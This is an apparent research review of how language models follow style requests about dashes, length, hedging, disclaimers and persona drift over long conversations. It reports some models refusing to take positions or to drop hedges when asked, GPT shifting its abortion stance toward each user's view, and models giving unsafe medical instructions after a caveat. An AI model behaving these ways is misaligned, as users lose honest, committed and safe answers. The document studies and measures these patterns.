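The estimates are rough. With no instruction, DeepSeek V3 used 6.95 dashes per 1,000 words in the first experiment and 8.66 in the second, so differences of one or two dashes may be chance. The ban's effect on GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek V3 is larger. Freeburg also asked for 5,000-word essays on three topics. In these, the ban halved GPT-4.1's rate from 14.03 to 6.97 dashes per 1,000 words, while Claude Opus 4.6 again used none under the ban. The ban may be weaker in longer texts, but three essays are too few to be sure.

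Freeburg argues that pretraining on text full of Markdown teaches models to mark boundaries with dashes, and that post-training amplifies the habit in some models. The prose-only instruction removes lists but not dashes, because dashes are also ordinary punctuation.

In the one direct test of post-training's role, it reduced both dashes and formatting rather than amplifying them. Freeburg compared one pair of models, Llama 3.1 8B before and after post-training. The earlier version produced four dashes in 8,186 words and 28 formatting features, such as headings and bullets. The post-trained version produced no dashes in 9,241 words and five formatting features.

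The claim that post-training amplifies dashes in other models rests on comparisons between companies. Freeburg reasons that the companies all train on similar web text, so the large differences in dashes must come from later stages. But the companies also select pretraining data differently, and outsiders can't run the before-and-after comparison on GPT-4.1 or Claude because their versions from before post-training are not public. Freeburg acknowledges this gap, and that the theory is hard to refute because it can explain many dashes as amplification and few as suppression. One rival explanation is that models learned to use dashes from nineteenth-century books, which used them heavily.

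Developers can change ChatGPT's habit of using em dashes. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman Says New ChatGPT Is So Obedient* (2025) reported that Altman announced in November 2025 that ChatGPT would now avoid them when a user tells it to. The announcement concerned custom instructions, which are standing requests that ChatGPT applies to every conversation. According to Engadget's *OpenAI says ChatGPT will listen*, ChatGPT had previously ignored such requests.

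OpenAI's own post claimed less than Altman's. According to heise online's *Sam Altman*, it described ChatGPT as "now better at" not using em dashes, which means some could still appear. Freeburg's early 2026 result of zero em dashes for GPT-5.4 fits the announcement, but that test put the instruction in the prompt of a single exchange. A standing request also has to hold over a long conversation, where a model has more opportunity to return to its default.

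### Requests about length

Early tests found that models often failed to be brief when asked. In *Verbosity ≠ Veracity*, Zhang, Das and Zhang (2024) gave fourteen models questions whose correct answers were at most three words long. They told the models to answer as concisely as possible, in a single phrase if they could, and counted any answer of more than three tokens as verbose. GPT-4 was verbose in 50.4% of its answers. Averaged over five sets of questions, the rate ranged from 14% for Llama 3 70B to 74% for Mistral 7B.

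The researchers call this behavior verbosity compensation, by analogy with people who talk around a question when they are unsure of the answer. They sorted the padding into five types: repeating the question, listing several possible answers, being vague, adding detail and adding formatting. For example, when one model was asked for the size of a dataset, it replied "It is very large" when the answer was 3,029.

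A single phrase can easily run to five words, so the three-token limit is stricter than the instruction, and these rates overstate how often the models disobeyed. The link with uncertainty is more informative. On all five sets of questions, the models were less certain when they gave verbose answers. On questions about research papers, the verbose answers also contained 27.6 percentage points less of the correct answer. Like acquiescence in people, a default style may be strongest when the model doesn't know what to say. But difficult questions could also cause the padding and the errors separately.

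More recent models come close to short targets. In *When Verifiable Counts Depend on Wording*, Zhan, Hu and colleagues (2026) asked eleven models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, for answers of exactly 5, 8, 10 or 12 words. The models hit the exact number only 49.5% of the time, but their average error was 0.71 words. That error would be tiny compared with the gap between the request and a default answer of, say, 60 words.

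Errors are larger for longer passages. In 2026, *A Closed-Loop Control Architecture for Reliable Constraint Satisfaction in LLM Text Generation* tested GPT-5 mini, Grok 4.1 Fast and Gemini 3 Flash on writing passages of a set length and reading difficulty. The models missed the requested word count by 7 to 12% on average, even though they could try again when the length was off.

The same models did much worse on difficulty, landing in the requested band in less than a third of cases. Passages for the two easiest levels were too easy, and passages for the harder levels were too hard. The models were therefore not reverting to a default of medium difficulty, which would have produced the opposite errors.

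Many users set a maximum and don't care about the exact length. *Measuring Argument Salience in LLM Responses* (2026) set limits of 50, 100, 150, 200 and 1,000 words on answers about 28 topics. Every model's average was below every limit. Grok 4 averaged only 28% of the 1,000-word limit, which is not a failure because a limit permits shorter answers. Claude Sonnet 4.5 averaged 98% of the 50-word limit, which is close enough that many of its answers could have exceeded it.

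*LIFEBench* (2025) tested length instructions across many tasks and found that models were generally unreliable at following them, especially when the requested length was large. Models often stopped far short of the maximum length their developers advertised, which a preference for long answers can't explain.

In *MA-Bench*, Lafuente-Mercado, Sincero and colleagues (2026) had sixteen models read a large packet of documents and write a military planning brief. The models included GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5, which are among the newest tested on length. The prompt set a limit of 3,000 words. Only 285 of the 480 or more briefs stayed below the limit, and the researchers cut off the rest at 3,000 words before grading.

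These overruns may have come from trying to include everything the task called for rather than from a habit of writing at length. The packets ran to as many as 243,000 characters, and the prompt listed twelve steps of analysis to cover, so the models had to balance completeness against the limit. Longer briefs also tended to score higher, with a rank correlation between length and score of 0.70 without the limit and 0.26 with it.

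### What obeying can cost

Obeying a request about style can make a model's answer worse. *One Token Away from Collapse* (Baghaei Potraghloo, Azizi and colleagues, 2026) took 40 prompts that call for detailed answers and added small bans, for example on commas, bullet points or the word "the". The bans did not mention length, but for one prompt, banning commas shortened Llama 3.1 8B's answer from 685 tokens to 297.

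GPT-4o compared each answer written under the ban with one written without it and rated how thoroughly each covered the topic. Ratings fell for all seven models under the ban, by between 17% (Mistral 7B) and 48% (Qwen 2.5 7B). The drop was 35% for Llama 3.3 70B and 26% for the 8B Llama model. Ten people rated answers from three of the models without knowing which were written under the ban, and their ratings fell by about the same amount.

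Users are more likely to ban bullet points than commas, and banning bullet points did less harm. It lowered GPT-4o's ratings of the two small Llama and Qwen models by 17% and 18%, and of Mistral by only 3%. The most surprising result was that telling Qwen to skip opening pleasantries such as "Certainly!" shortened its average answer from 448 words to 113.

The shorter answers also contained less information. GPT-4o listed the factual claims in a sample of unrestricted answers and found only 49.8% of them in the corresponding restricted answers. This figure probably overstates the loss, because a second unrestricted answer to the same question would also have omitted some of those claims.

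The models could usually have done better. Baghaei Potraghloo and colleagues tested three of them on ten prompts and two of the bans, letting each model answer freely and then rewrite its answer to obey the ban. The table shows how much of the original length remained.

| Model | Ban given with the question | Answer first, then rewrite |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 49% | 96% |
| Mistral 7B | 52% | 91% |
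| Qwen 2.5 7B | 13% | 59% |

The researchers conclude that the models plan a shorter answer as soon as they read the ban. They trained a linear predictor on the models' internal activity at the end of the prompt, before the answer began. It explained between 51% and 94% of the variation in answer length, and it did best on the models that lost the most. That pattern is weaker evidence than it seems, because a predictor that only detected whether the prompt contained a ban would also do best on those models, where the ban affects length most. The rewriting experiment supports the researchers' conclusion more convincingly.

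Post-training seems to cause much of the fragility. Before post-training, the Llama and Mistral models lost 8% and 11% under the same bans, and Qwen gained 7%. But their unrestricted answers scored only about 6 out of 10 then, compared with 8 or 9 after post-training, so their scores had less room to fall. The evidence is weak for Mistral, whose loss grew only from 11% to 17% with post-training.

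A test that only counts dashes will give a perfect score to a model that responds to a ban on dashes with a two-line answer, even if the user wanted a full essay. Rating the restricted answers alone doesn't reliably catch this. When GPT-4o-mini rated Llama's answers one at a time, the measured drop was 3.5%, but when it compared them side by side with the unrestricted versions, the drop was 23.4%. A test of style requests should therefore check the style and also compare the content with that of an unrestricted answer. None of the seven models is among the leading models of 2026, so the size of the drop in current chatbots is unknown.

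### Four causes of failure

When an answer doesn't follow a request about length, formatting or punctuation, the cause may be a trained default style or something more mundane. These causes have different signs, and simple changes to the prompt can help tell them apart.

| Cause | What the answers look like | A useful check |
|---|---|---|
| The model does not notice the request | Much like the default | Make the same request alone in a short prompt |
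| The model cannot count well enough | Misses that grow with the requested length | Ask for something that needs no counting |
| The model reads the request narrowly | The features named are gone, but related ones remain | Name the remaining feature |
| The default style persists | Less of the feature, but still some | Rule out the other three |

*Large Language Models Can Follow Instructions, But Not Many at Once* (2026) studies how models become more likely to miss a request when a prompt contains many of them. In its tests, Gemini Pro put its final answer inside the requested tags only 46.9% of the time. Otherwise, the checking program scored the model's reasoning text along with the answer, and recorded failures on constraints that the answer itself may have met.

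Even when a user makes only one request, its wording can affect how often models follow it. When Zhan and colleagues changed "Answer using exactly N words" to a sentence with the number at the end, exact compliance in nine models fell from 54.9% to 36.7%. "Avoid using any number of words other than N" lowered it to 33.8%. All three instructions mean the same thing, so a researcher who tries only one wording could mistake the effect of a poorly worded instruction for a trained habit.

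There is fairly direct evidence that models count badly. *Can LLMs Track Their Output Length?* (2026) had three small open models estimate the length of texts they had written, and their errors grew as the texts got longer. Of the two Qwen models, the one that estimated length better also came closer to requested lengths. Llama 3.1 8B counted words better than tokens, and it also obeyed word limits better than token limits.

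Poor counting can make a model miss length targets in only one direction. A model that consistently underestimates its own length will overrun every limit, just as a model with a habit of writing at length would. Asking for responses longer than the default, as well as shorter ones, can help tell the two causes apart.

Narrow reading explains part of the dash results. GPT-4.1 used 8.20 dashes per 1,000 words under the prose-only instruction and 3.86 when the instruction named the dash. DeepSeek V3 went from 4.75 to 1.57, so the explicit request removed more than half of the remaining dashes in both models. Length requests can be ambiguous too. *Interpreting and Controlling Model Behavior via Constitutions for Atomic Concept Edits* (2026), which catalogs changes to prompts that do and don't work, warns that GPT-5 may not treat a vaguely worded length limit as an instruction to write less.

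GPT-4.1 kept using some dashes under the direct ban, which is the best evidence for style persistence in a single exchange. The prompt was short, the ban named the dash, and the model could comply without counting. The ban did eliminate two thirds of the dashes.

Freeburg reports only averages, so it is unclear how the dashes were distributed across essays. GPT-4.1 may have put about four in every essay, which would suggest that the ban weakened the habit without removing it. Or it may have used none in two essays out of three and its usual number in the third, which would look more like a failure to detect the request. Counts for each essay would show which happened.

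## Hedging when the user asks for a direct answer

A ban on em dashes takes almost nothing away from the reader, because a comma will usually do the same job. Hedges are harder to judge. When a chatbot writes "the treaty was probably signed in 1868", the word "probably" may be a habit, or it may be the most useful word in the sentence because the chatbot is unsure of the date. If it is unsure, a bare "1868" fully meets a user's demand for a direct answer but is a worse answer, because it hides the doubt.

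Researchers can't measure style persistence by counting hedges the way they can by counting dashes, because some hedges carry information. They first have to find out which ones do.

### Four kinds of hedge

People use the word "hedging" for several different things. Suppose a user with a sprained ankle asks, "Ibuprofen or paracetamol? Just pick one."

| Kind of hedge | Possible answer |
|---|---|
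| Calibrated statement of uncertainty | "Ibuprofen, but I'm only about 60% sure it works better for sprains." |
| Stock disclaimer | "I am an AI, not a doctor, and this is not medical advice." |
| Refusal to choose | "Both have advantages, and the right one depends on your situation." |
| Vague wording | "Pain relief makes a real difference with injuries like this." |

A model's stated confidence is calibrated if it matches how often answers given with that confidence are right. For example, about 60% of the answers a model gives with "60% sure" should be correct. An answer with this hedge still follows the user's request for a direct answer, since the model picked one.

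The disclaimer is true whether the advice is good or bad. The refusal to choose directly violates the request. Vague wording is the easiest to miss, because a program that searches for words like "perhaps" would find nothing in that last answer.

Some hedging phrases are also factual claims about the question. *Calibrating Verbal Uncertainty as a Linear Feature to Reduce Hallucinations* (2025) separates expressions of the speaker's doubt, such as "I'm really not sure about this one", from expressions that attribute the uncertainty to the question, such as "There's no straightforward answer to this question." If the question does have a straightforward answer and the model just hasn't learned it, the second phrase is false.

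### Refusals to choose and the midpoint

Refusing to choose is the hedge most like midpoint style, and it is ambiguous in the same way. *Are LLMs (Really) Ideological?* (2025) cites survey research in which people chose the middle category both when they held a moderate opinion, which is a real answer, and when they were undecided. It also cites a finding that offering a middle option makes questions more valid on topics where many people are neutral, and less valid on polarizing ones.

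"It depends on your needs" is a good answer about two laptops with different strengths if the user hasn't described any needs, but it is an evasion if one laptop is cheaper, lighter and faster. Researchers could use pairs where one option is better in every respect to measure how often a model hedges without good reason.

Forcing a model to choose between two options prevents it from refusing, but doesn't resolve the ambiguity in its preference. *Mind the Gap* (2026) let 24 models answer "Equal Preference" or "Depends" when asked which of two options they preferred. The models gave one of these neutral answers between 48.2% and 100% of the time, and some, such as Qwen3 8B, mostly chose "Depends". A test that allowed only the two options would have recorded a preference every time.

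*Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?* (2024) tested ten older models on 62 political statements, each with four options from strong disagreement to strong agreement. Without an instruction to pick one, all ten models often gave no valid choice, and one version of GPT-3.5 gave only one valid answer. Instructions that forced a choice changed the models' answers substantially, so forced answers may not reliably show what a model would say in ordinary use.

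*Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants* (Timoneda, 2026) reports a preregistered experiment with 7,500 conversations across six AI systems. A scripted user revealed a political leaning through small talk, asked a question and then pressed twice for a direct answer. Timoneda counted answers that took no position as refusals.

OpenAI's GPT took a position on abortion with every kind of user, and Google's Gemma never did. Claude took one 35% of the time with strongly conservative users and almost never with anyone else. But all six systems sided with the user on whether pineapple belongs on pizza. They were therefore able to commit to an opinion, and their refusals depended on the topic.

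Refusals of this kind are not strictly a response style, and if they follow from a developer's rule about contested politics, they don't count as overrides either. As Timoneda notes, outsiders usually can't tell whether such behavior comes from training, a hidden system prompt or a filter. GPT answered directly, but its position on abortion moved toward whatever the user already believed, so a user who pressed for a straight answer learned little from it.

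### Comparing hedges with errors

A researcher can test whether a model's hedges carry information by asking it many questions with known answers and known difficulty, then comparing how often it hedges with how often it is wrong at each level of difficulty. The hedges are informative if they become more frequent as errors do, and only a matter of style if their frequency stays the same. The researcher has to count hedges in the model's actual answers, because its description of its own caution may not match them.

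Suppose two models each answer 100 questions, get 20 wrong and hedge 20 times. Model A hedges only on the questions it gets wrong, while Model B hedges at the same rate on right and wrong answers.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers with a hedge | 20 of 20 | 4 of 20 |
| Right answers with a hedge | 0 of 80 | 16 of 80 |
| Accuracy of hedged answers | 0% | 80% |
| Accuracy of unhedged answers | 100% | 80% |

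If a user asks both models for straight answers, both stop hedging. This removes nothing useful from Model B's answers, since the ones it hedged were as reliable as the rest, but Model A's hedges were the user's only sign of which 20 answers to check. A test that only counted hedges would give both models a perfect score.

No real model can identify exactly which of its answers are wrong, so Model A is an ideal case. Even a perfectly calibrated model will hedge on some answers that turn out to be right. The choice of questions can also make hedging look more informative than it is. For example, a model that hedges on every medical question will look informative if medicine is its weakest subject, so researchers should also compare hedging on right and wrong answers within each subject.

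*Wrong with Confidence* (Sadi, Tasin et al., 2026) reports the closest published experiment to this test. It tested five open models on 142 factual questions without asking how confident they were, so any hedging was the models' default behavior. Human raters found a hedge in 24.7% of the wrong answers and 11.1% of the right ones. Hedged answers were wrong 64.0% of the time, compared with 40.2% for unhedged answers.

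These models fall between Model A and Model B, but much closer to B. A common summary figure, the AUROC, is the chance that a randomly chosen wrong answer is worded more doubtfully than a randomly chosen right one, counting ties as half. Model A would score 1 and Model B 0.5. The five models together scored 0.56.

Two features of the experiment may have lowered the number of hedges. The system prompt told the models to answer "accurately and concisely", which could discourage qualifications, and the raters counted weak qualifiers such as "likely" separately from hedges.

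Sadi and colleagues also asked each question with a crucial detail missing, such as which tribe "this chief" belonged to, without naming Geronimo. The models asked for clarification or declined about a third of the time. When they answered anyway, they were wrong 52.0% of the time, up from 39.1% with the full question. Hedges would have been useful here, but the models hedged only slightly more of their wrong answers than they did with the full questions (27.3% against 22.3%), a difference that could be chance. Only 5.7% of the answers mentioned the missing detail or said what the model had assumed.

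Hedges can indicate how likely an answer is to be correct. In *Don't Pick a Winner* (2026), two open models stated what they knew "as far as I know", and the researchers grouped the answers by wording. When the Qwen model said it was confident, it was right 79.9% of the time. With "I believe" or "likely", it was right 41.7% of the time, and with "not sure" or "possibly", 28.3%. The Llama model's accuracy fell in the same order, from 70.9% to 30.0%. Telling either model to leave out the qualifiers would remove a useful guide to its errors, although Qwen used no such words in 67% of its answers.

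### Asking for a straight answer

*Demands Are All You Need* (2026), an experiment by a high-school student, tested how asking for directness affects hedging. Three small models (GPT-4o-mini, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash) answered 100 questions, half factual and half matters of opinion. Each question appeared in three versions. One invited caveats, one added nothing, and one added "I need a straight answer. No maybes, no qualifiers, just tell me." GPT-4o-mini then rated the hedging in all 900 answers from 0 (none) to 4 (avoids commitment).

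| Type of question | Caveats invited | Nothing added | Straight answer demanded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opinion | 2.38 | 1.59 | 0.43 |
| Factual | 0.81 | 0.07 | 0.00 |

Demanding a direct answer removed almost three quarters of the default hedging on questions of opinion. The spread of the scores suggests that most answers had no hedging left and a minority kept a good deal of it. For example, one model said by default that the best programming language for beginners "is often considered to be Python", but said that it is Python when told to answer directly.

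In one case, Claude Haiku 4.5 was asked whether eating meat is ethical. It said no, then hedged at the end of the answer, adding that it had removed the qualifiers only because the user wanted none and that leaving them out was misleading. In several cases, Gemini refused the instruction not to hedge and explained why. A simple count would include these answers as style persistence because they hedged despite an explicit request not to, but they look more like objections to the request than like a habit.

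The ratings are rough. A human who rescored 100 answers matched the original score exactly 67% of the time and came within a point of it 92% of the time. The experiment also didn't measure correctness, and its factual questions, such as who wrote *Hamlet*, were so easy that the models had almost nothing to hedge about. It therefore shows that small models can drop their hedges on request, but not whether they drop useful ones. To test that, one could repeat the experiment with hard factual questions and compare the number of wrong answers with and without the request for directness. The comparison should also cover the content of the answers, since even a ban on commas can make answers less substantial.

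### Medical disclaimers

Most of the models in a 2025 study almost never wrote "I am an AI, not a doctor", which many users think of as the typical chatbot hedge. In *A Systematic Analysis of Declining Medical Safety Messaging in Generative AI Models*, Sharma, Alaa and Daneshjou (2025) sent 500 medical questions from real internet searches to models released between 2022 and 2025. They counted a disclaimer only when the model said that it wasn't a medical professional or wasn't qualified to give medical advice.

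The share of answers with a disclaimer fell from 26.3% for the 2022 model to 12.4% for models from 2023, 7.5% for 2024 and 0.97% for 2025. GPT-4.5 and Grok 3 included none. The 2022 figure comes from one model, GPT-3.5 Turbo, which added disclaimers to 80.7% of its answers about mental health but 0.3% of those about drug safety.

Sharma and colleagues report a similar fall for questions about medical images, from 19.6% to 1.05%, but the second figure is hard to reconcile with their results for individual models. Gemini 2.0 Flash, one of the four models from 2025, added a disclaimer to 68.8% of its answers about chest X-rays and more than a quarter of those about mammograms and skin images.

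Models that read the images more accurately included fewer disclaimers (a correlation of −0.64). But newer models tend to be more accurate and to include fewer disclaimers, so the correlation doesn't show that any one model adds them where it is likely to be wrong. Models did include them more often for high-risk images, such as probable cancers, than for low-risk ones.

The decline has not continued evenly. *Curbside Chatbots* (Flathers, Noorily and colleagues, 2026) examined 35,055 answers about mental health from 41 models and found a not-a-doctor disclaimer in 11% of them. Twenty-one models included one in less than 2% of their answers, but Qwen 3.5 Plus included one in 91%. Grok 4.3 included one in more than half of its answers to patients, although Grok 3 had none in the earlier study. *Curbside Chatbots* found no clear pattern by developer or model generation.

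Formal disclaimers have mostly gone, but chatbots still usually advise users to see a doctor. Sharma and colleagues didn't count this advice as a disclaimer. Flathers and colleagues counted it separately and found it in 85% of all answers, and in 95% of answers to patients and people caring for them. These figures come from an automated judge, which found such advice somewhat more often than human coders did. In a validation sample, the judge found it in 85% of answers and the human coders in 74%.

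The same study presented each case to models as if from a clinician, a caregiver or the patient. When models mentioned antipsychotic drugs for obsessive-compulsive disorder, they gave a dose in 80 of 211 answers to clinicians but in only 4 of 82 answers to caregivers and patients, who tended to get phrases like "sometimes doctors add a low-dose antipsychotic". Leaving out the dose for lay users may well be sensible, but the models had the more precise information, so their vagueness didn't reflect uncertainty.

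A caveat doesn't make an answer cautious. *MedPRESS* (2026), a test in which patients push for unsafe medical advice, found that many unsafe answers included a warning or a recommendation to seek care, followed by instructions for going ahead anyway.

Caveats can also disappear when a user asks for brevity. Han (2026), in *Off-Target Effects of Response-Style Alignment in a Korean 27B Language Model*, trained a model to write short answers without lists. Unprompted warnings about investments, for example that the customer could lose the money, fell by about 22 percentage points. Most of the drop came from length alone, since the difference vanished when Han gave both the original and the retrained model a limit of 200 characters. Han could not confirm afterwards which model had produced which of these answers, so the result needs repeating. If it holds, a user who asks for two sentences about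 an investment may lose a warning they would have wanted.

### Training that makes models sound too certain

Most of the evidence suggests that post-training makes chatbots less likely to express doubt, despite the common claim that it makes them timid. *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) compared phrases that strengthen a claim, such as "I'm certain", with phrases that weaken it, such as "I think". Models trained with RLHF used more strengtheners than weakeners, while models without that training did the opposite.

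The researchers traced this to the reward. A reward model gave plain statements an average score of 4.03, strengthened ones 0.82 and weakened ones −1.86. If those scores follow the Bradley-Terry formula, the gap between plain and weakened statements means the plain one would win more than 99% of comparisons. The human raters whose choices the researchers examined disliked hedging, but they had no special liking for certainty and slightly preferred plain statements to strengthened ones.

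Newer reward models, including the five that Fein and colleagues tested, also penalize admissions of doubt. The researchers proposed that a good reward model should rank a direct correct answer first, then a hedged correct one, a hedged wrong one and finally a direct wrong one. When they removed the part of each model's internal activity that corresponded to hedging, the models scored direct wording higher on questions where they had ranked the answers correctly, and hedged wording higher where they had not. The models evidently had some information about when doubt was appropriate, but a general penalty on hedging had outweighed it. *BIASREDUCER* (Liu, Miao and colleagues, 2026) likewise lists confidence and length among the features that reward models can favor over correctness.

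Most benchmarks give "I don't know" the same zero as a wrong answer (*Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, 2026). A blind guess on a question with four options scores a quarter of a point on average, so developers who train for high scores will get models that guess.

*Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) reviews research which found that the probabilities a model assigns to possible answers match its accuracy fairly well after pretraining, but much less well after post-training. Users never see these probabilities, so this is only indirect evidence about how models word their answers. The paper also cites a finding that the confidence post-trained models state in words is better calibrated than their probabilities.

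Still, the common claim is partly right, because training can add other kinds of hedging, such as the vague wording that reward models favored in Bharadwaj and colleagues' tests. Developers' rules may explain why some systems never take a side on abortion. GPT-3.5 Turbo probably learned after pretraining to say that it is an AI and not a doctor, since few people on the web describe themselves as AIs. Later training seems to have mostly removed that disclaimer.

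When asked about the sprained ankle, a chatbot trained this way might therefore leave out "I'm only about 60% sure", which the user could have used, and keep "it depends on your situation", which the user had asked it not to say. Asking for "no qualifiers" rules out both statements, while asking the model to "pick one and say how sure you are" rules out only the evasion. A researcher can also check the response to the second request by seeing whether the model chose an option and whether its stated confidence matches how often it has been right.

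## The return to the default style over a long conversation

Suppose a user tells a chatbot to give only instructions, without sympathy. The first ten replies are brisk and impersonal, but the fortieth opens with "I'm so sorry you're going through this." A test with only one question and one answer would miss this change.

Long conversations also make it easier to tell whether a model could do what the user asked. A "cold" tone is hard to define, but if a model wrote that way for its first ten replies, it was able to comply, and those replies are examples of compliance.

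### The default lock-in study

Reani, Zhang and Tian (2026), in *The Governance of Human-LLM Interaction*, tested how long a requested style lasts in 100-turn conversations. They had DeepSeek-V3 write the user's side of 100 conversations, 25 each about entertainment, finance, medicine and mental health. They then sent these fixed messages, one at a time, to DeepSeek-V3 itself, GPT-4o mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash. Each model went through every conversation three times, once with no special instruction, once told to be sarcastic and once told to be cold, for a total of 90,000 replies.

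The instructions were in the system prompt, the text that a developer places before a conversation. The cold instructions called for useful advice in a formal, procedural and emotionless tone, and the sarcastic ones called for sound advice delivered with mockery. Both included three sample dialogues.

DeepSeek-V3 also judged the replies, scoring each from 1 to 7 on harm, negative emotion, inappropriateness, empathic language and anthropomorphism (how humanlike the chatbot seems).

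Some messages call for more sympathy than others, so a raw empathy score says little about drift. Reani and colleagues therefore compared each reply with the same model's default reply to the same message:

distance = |score with the instruction − score without it|

For the cold style, the researchers averaged the distances on empathic language and anthropomorphism. For the sarcastic style, they averaged the distances on the other three measures. Suppose that at turn 20 the default reply scores 5 on both of the cold style's measures and the cold reply scores 2, a distance of 3. If the scores at turn 90 are 5 and 3, the distance is 2, so the difference the user asked for has shrunk by a third. The researchers fitted a straight line to the distances and calculated the change from turn 1 to turn 100.

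| Style | Model | Distance in early turns | Distance in late turns | Fitted change, turn 1 to 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cold | DeepSeek-V3 | 2.71 | 1.96 | −1.15 |
| Cold | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 2.97 | 2.51 | −0.69 |
| Cold | GPT-4o mini | 2.61 | 2.12 | −0.73 |
| Sarcastic | DeepSeek-V3 | 2.78 | 1.16 | −2.47 |
| Sarcastic | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 3.80 | 3.65 | −0.23 |
| Sarcastic | GPT-4o mini | 2.84 | 1.12 | −2.56 |

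The early figures average the first 33 turns, which is why they differ from the late ones by less than the fitted change.

The cold style weakened in all three models, but late replies kept between 72% and 85% of the early replies' distance from the default style. Sarcasm weakened by about 60% in DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o mini, but by only 4% in Gemini. So a long conversation doesn't always return a model to its default style, even with the same instruction and user messages.

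Part of the convergence in the cold condition came from the default replies. DeepSeek-V3's cold replies rose by 0.82 points on both measures, while their distance from the default replies fell by 1.15. If the cold replies nearly always scored below the default ones, the default replies must have become less warm by the remaining 0.33 points. The same subtraction gives 0.29 points for Gemini and 0.21 for GPT-4o mini. Across the three models, this accounts for 29% to 42% of the convergence. The
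 decline makes it less likely that the cold replies warmed up simply because the scripted users became more emotional. Both sets of replies answered the same messages, so more emotional users should have made the default replies warmer too.

The return to the default style also varied by subject. The cold style's distance fell by 1.29 points in mental health, 0.92 in medicine, and about 0.6 in finance and entertainment. Sarcasm declined most in finance (2.45 points) and least in entertainment (1.02). Another regression in the same paper gives smaller falls, but it also shows less convergence in entertainment than in the other three subjects combined.

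### How far to trust the result

All three models are well behind current models, and GPT-4o mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash were lighter versions even when new. The users were synthetic and never reacted to what the chatbot wrote. A real person who had asked the chatbot not to offer sympathy might complain as soon as it did, which would bring the request back into the conversation.

Few real conversations last 100 turns. *Persistent Personas?* (Luz de Araujo, Hedderich and colleagues, 2025) reports that more than 99.99% of the conversations in WildChat, a large collection of real chats, are shorter than the paper's own dialogues of just over 100 rounds. If the decline is linear, DeepSeek-V3's cold style would lose only about a tenth of a point in the first ten turns.

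The judge was much better at scoring empathy than anthropomorphism. On empathic language, its scores correlated at 0.97 with the average of five human raters and were typically off by 0.4 points. On anthropomorphism, the correlation was 0.54 and its scores were typically off by 2 points, though the humans also agreed less with each other. Random errors of that size would mostly cancel out over thousands of replies, but an error that grew during the conversation would look like drift. The finding doesn't depend on the anthropomorphism scores, though, because empathic language alone rose by 0.48 to 0.82 points.

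A more serious concern is that the examples given to the judge may have biased its scores. With every reply, the software gave the judge three human-rated examples, chosen to match the reply's instruction, subject and phase of the conversation. There were only 36 examples to choose from, all from an earlier run of DeepSeek-V3. If the late examples for the "cold" instruction happened to be warm, they could have raised the scores of late replies to that instruction from every model. The examples can't have completely determined the scores, since Gemini's sarcasm was scored the same way and barely changed. Rescoring the replies with examples from random phases would show how much of the drift is real.

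The study also used a sliding context window, which drops older text when a conversation gets too long. Reani and colleagues don't say how large the window was or whether the system prompt always stayed inside it, and a model can't follow an instruction that has been cut from its input. *Controlling Chat Style in Language Models via Single-Direction Editing* (2026) reports that a small Llama model with a limit of 8,192 tokens abruptly lost its requested style at turn 36, when the instruction fell out of the window. The cold replies in the lock-in study were still about two points from the default late in the conversation, which suggests that the models still had the instruction. But earlier cold replies in the window might have been enough to maintain the style.

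*Persistent Personas?* avoids this problem, because none of its conversations filled more than about three quarters of the model's context window. Luz de Araujo and colleagues had seven models play eight fictional characters, such as HAL 9000. The characters still faded, and the replies came to resemble those the same model gave with no character assigned. Word patterns typical of the character became rarer, default ones such as "As an AI" became more common, and by the end the researchers' software found 41% fewer patterns that distinguished the two sets of replies. The characters faded less in larger models. Playing a character involves knowledge as well as style, but the judge's ratings of style alone also fell.

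### Remembering the instruction without following it

Some models lose a requested style within four replies. In *Style Amnesia*, Lin, Chiang and Lee (2025) tested five spoken language models, which take in speech and answer in speech. They asked each model to keep one of ten styles, such as a sad voice, an Indian accent or a slow pace, throughout a conversation with a simulated user about one of 100 topics. Automatic judges checked every reply for the style, and the researchers calculated how far compliance fell from the first reply to replies two to four.

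GPT-4o mini's adherence to a sad voice fell by an average of 65.3 percentage points, and its adherence to an Indian accent fell by 49.7. For GPT-4o, the declines were 26.7 points for the sad voice and only 1.7 for the Indian accent. Happy and neutral voices and North American accents mostly persisted. Most of the models also used these styles when nobody specified an emotion or accent, so a request that matches the default may appear to last only because the model would use that style anyway.

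Lin and colleagues then asked the models before each later reply what style the user had requested. GPT-4o mini named the sad voice correctly every time. The other two commercial models, GPT-4o and Gemini Live, were right at least 97% of the time on every style tested. These models could still state the instruction while failing to carry it out.

Asking the question also made the models follow the instruction better. GPT-4o mini's loss fell from 65.3 to 30.3 points for the sad voice and from 49.7 to 14.9 for the accent. The question was a reminder as well as a memory test, because it put the restated instruction right next to the new reply.

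To look for a cause, the researchers measured attention, the weights that determine how much each earlier piece of the conversation contributes to the next one. In Step-Audio 2 mini, an open model, the instruction received about 8% of the attention during the first reply, less than 1% during the third and less than 0.6% during the fourth. They couldn't measure attention in the commercial models. Step-Audio 2 mini was unusual in that it often misremembered the instruction, and recalling it hardly helped, so the attention figures and the clearest recall results come from different models.

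The lock-in study treats the system prompt as an upper limit on how much control a user could have. *Style Amnesia* casts some doubt on this, because most of the spoken models followed style instructions less well when they were placed in the system prompt than in the user's first message. For GPT-4o mini, compliance with the instruction to use an Indian accent was nearly 80 points lower in the system prompt. If text models behave similarly, an ordinary request in the chat might last longer than the lock-in study implies.

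### Three explanations

**Fading attention.** Attention weights add up to one, so an instruction's share tends to shrink as the conversation grows. If a model spread its attention evenly, an instruction of P tokens followed by t others would receive P/(P + t) of it. A 50-token instruction would receive half the attention when 50 tokens follow it and 1% when 4,950 do.

In *A Conditional No-Hair Theorem for Transformers*, Xiang (2026) tested whether this dilution matters. Xiang gave small models two different prompts, each followed by the same human-written text, and measured how much the models' internal states still differed between the two cases. In the deeper layers, the difference shrank roughly in proportion to t^−0.6, where t is the length of the text, so ten times as much text reduced it to about a quarter. Artificially increasing attention to the prompt slowed or stopped the decline,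 which is good evidence that dilution causes the forgetting in these models.

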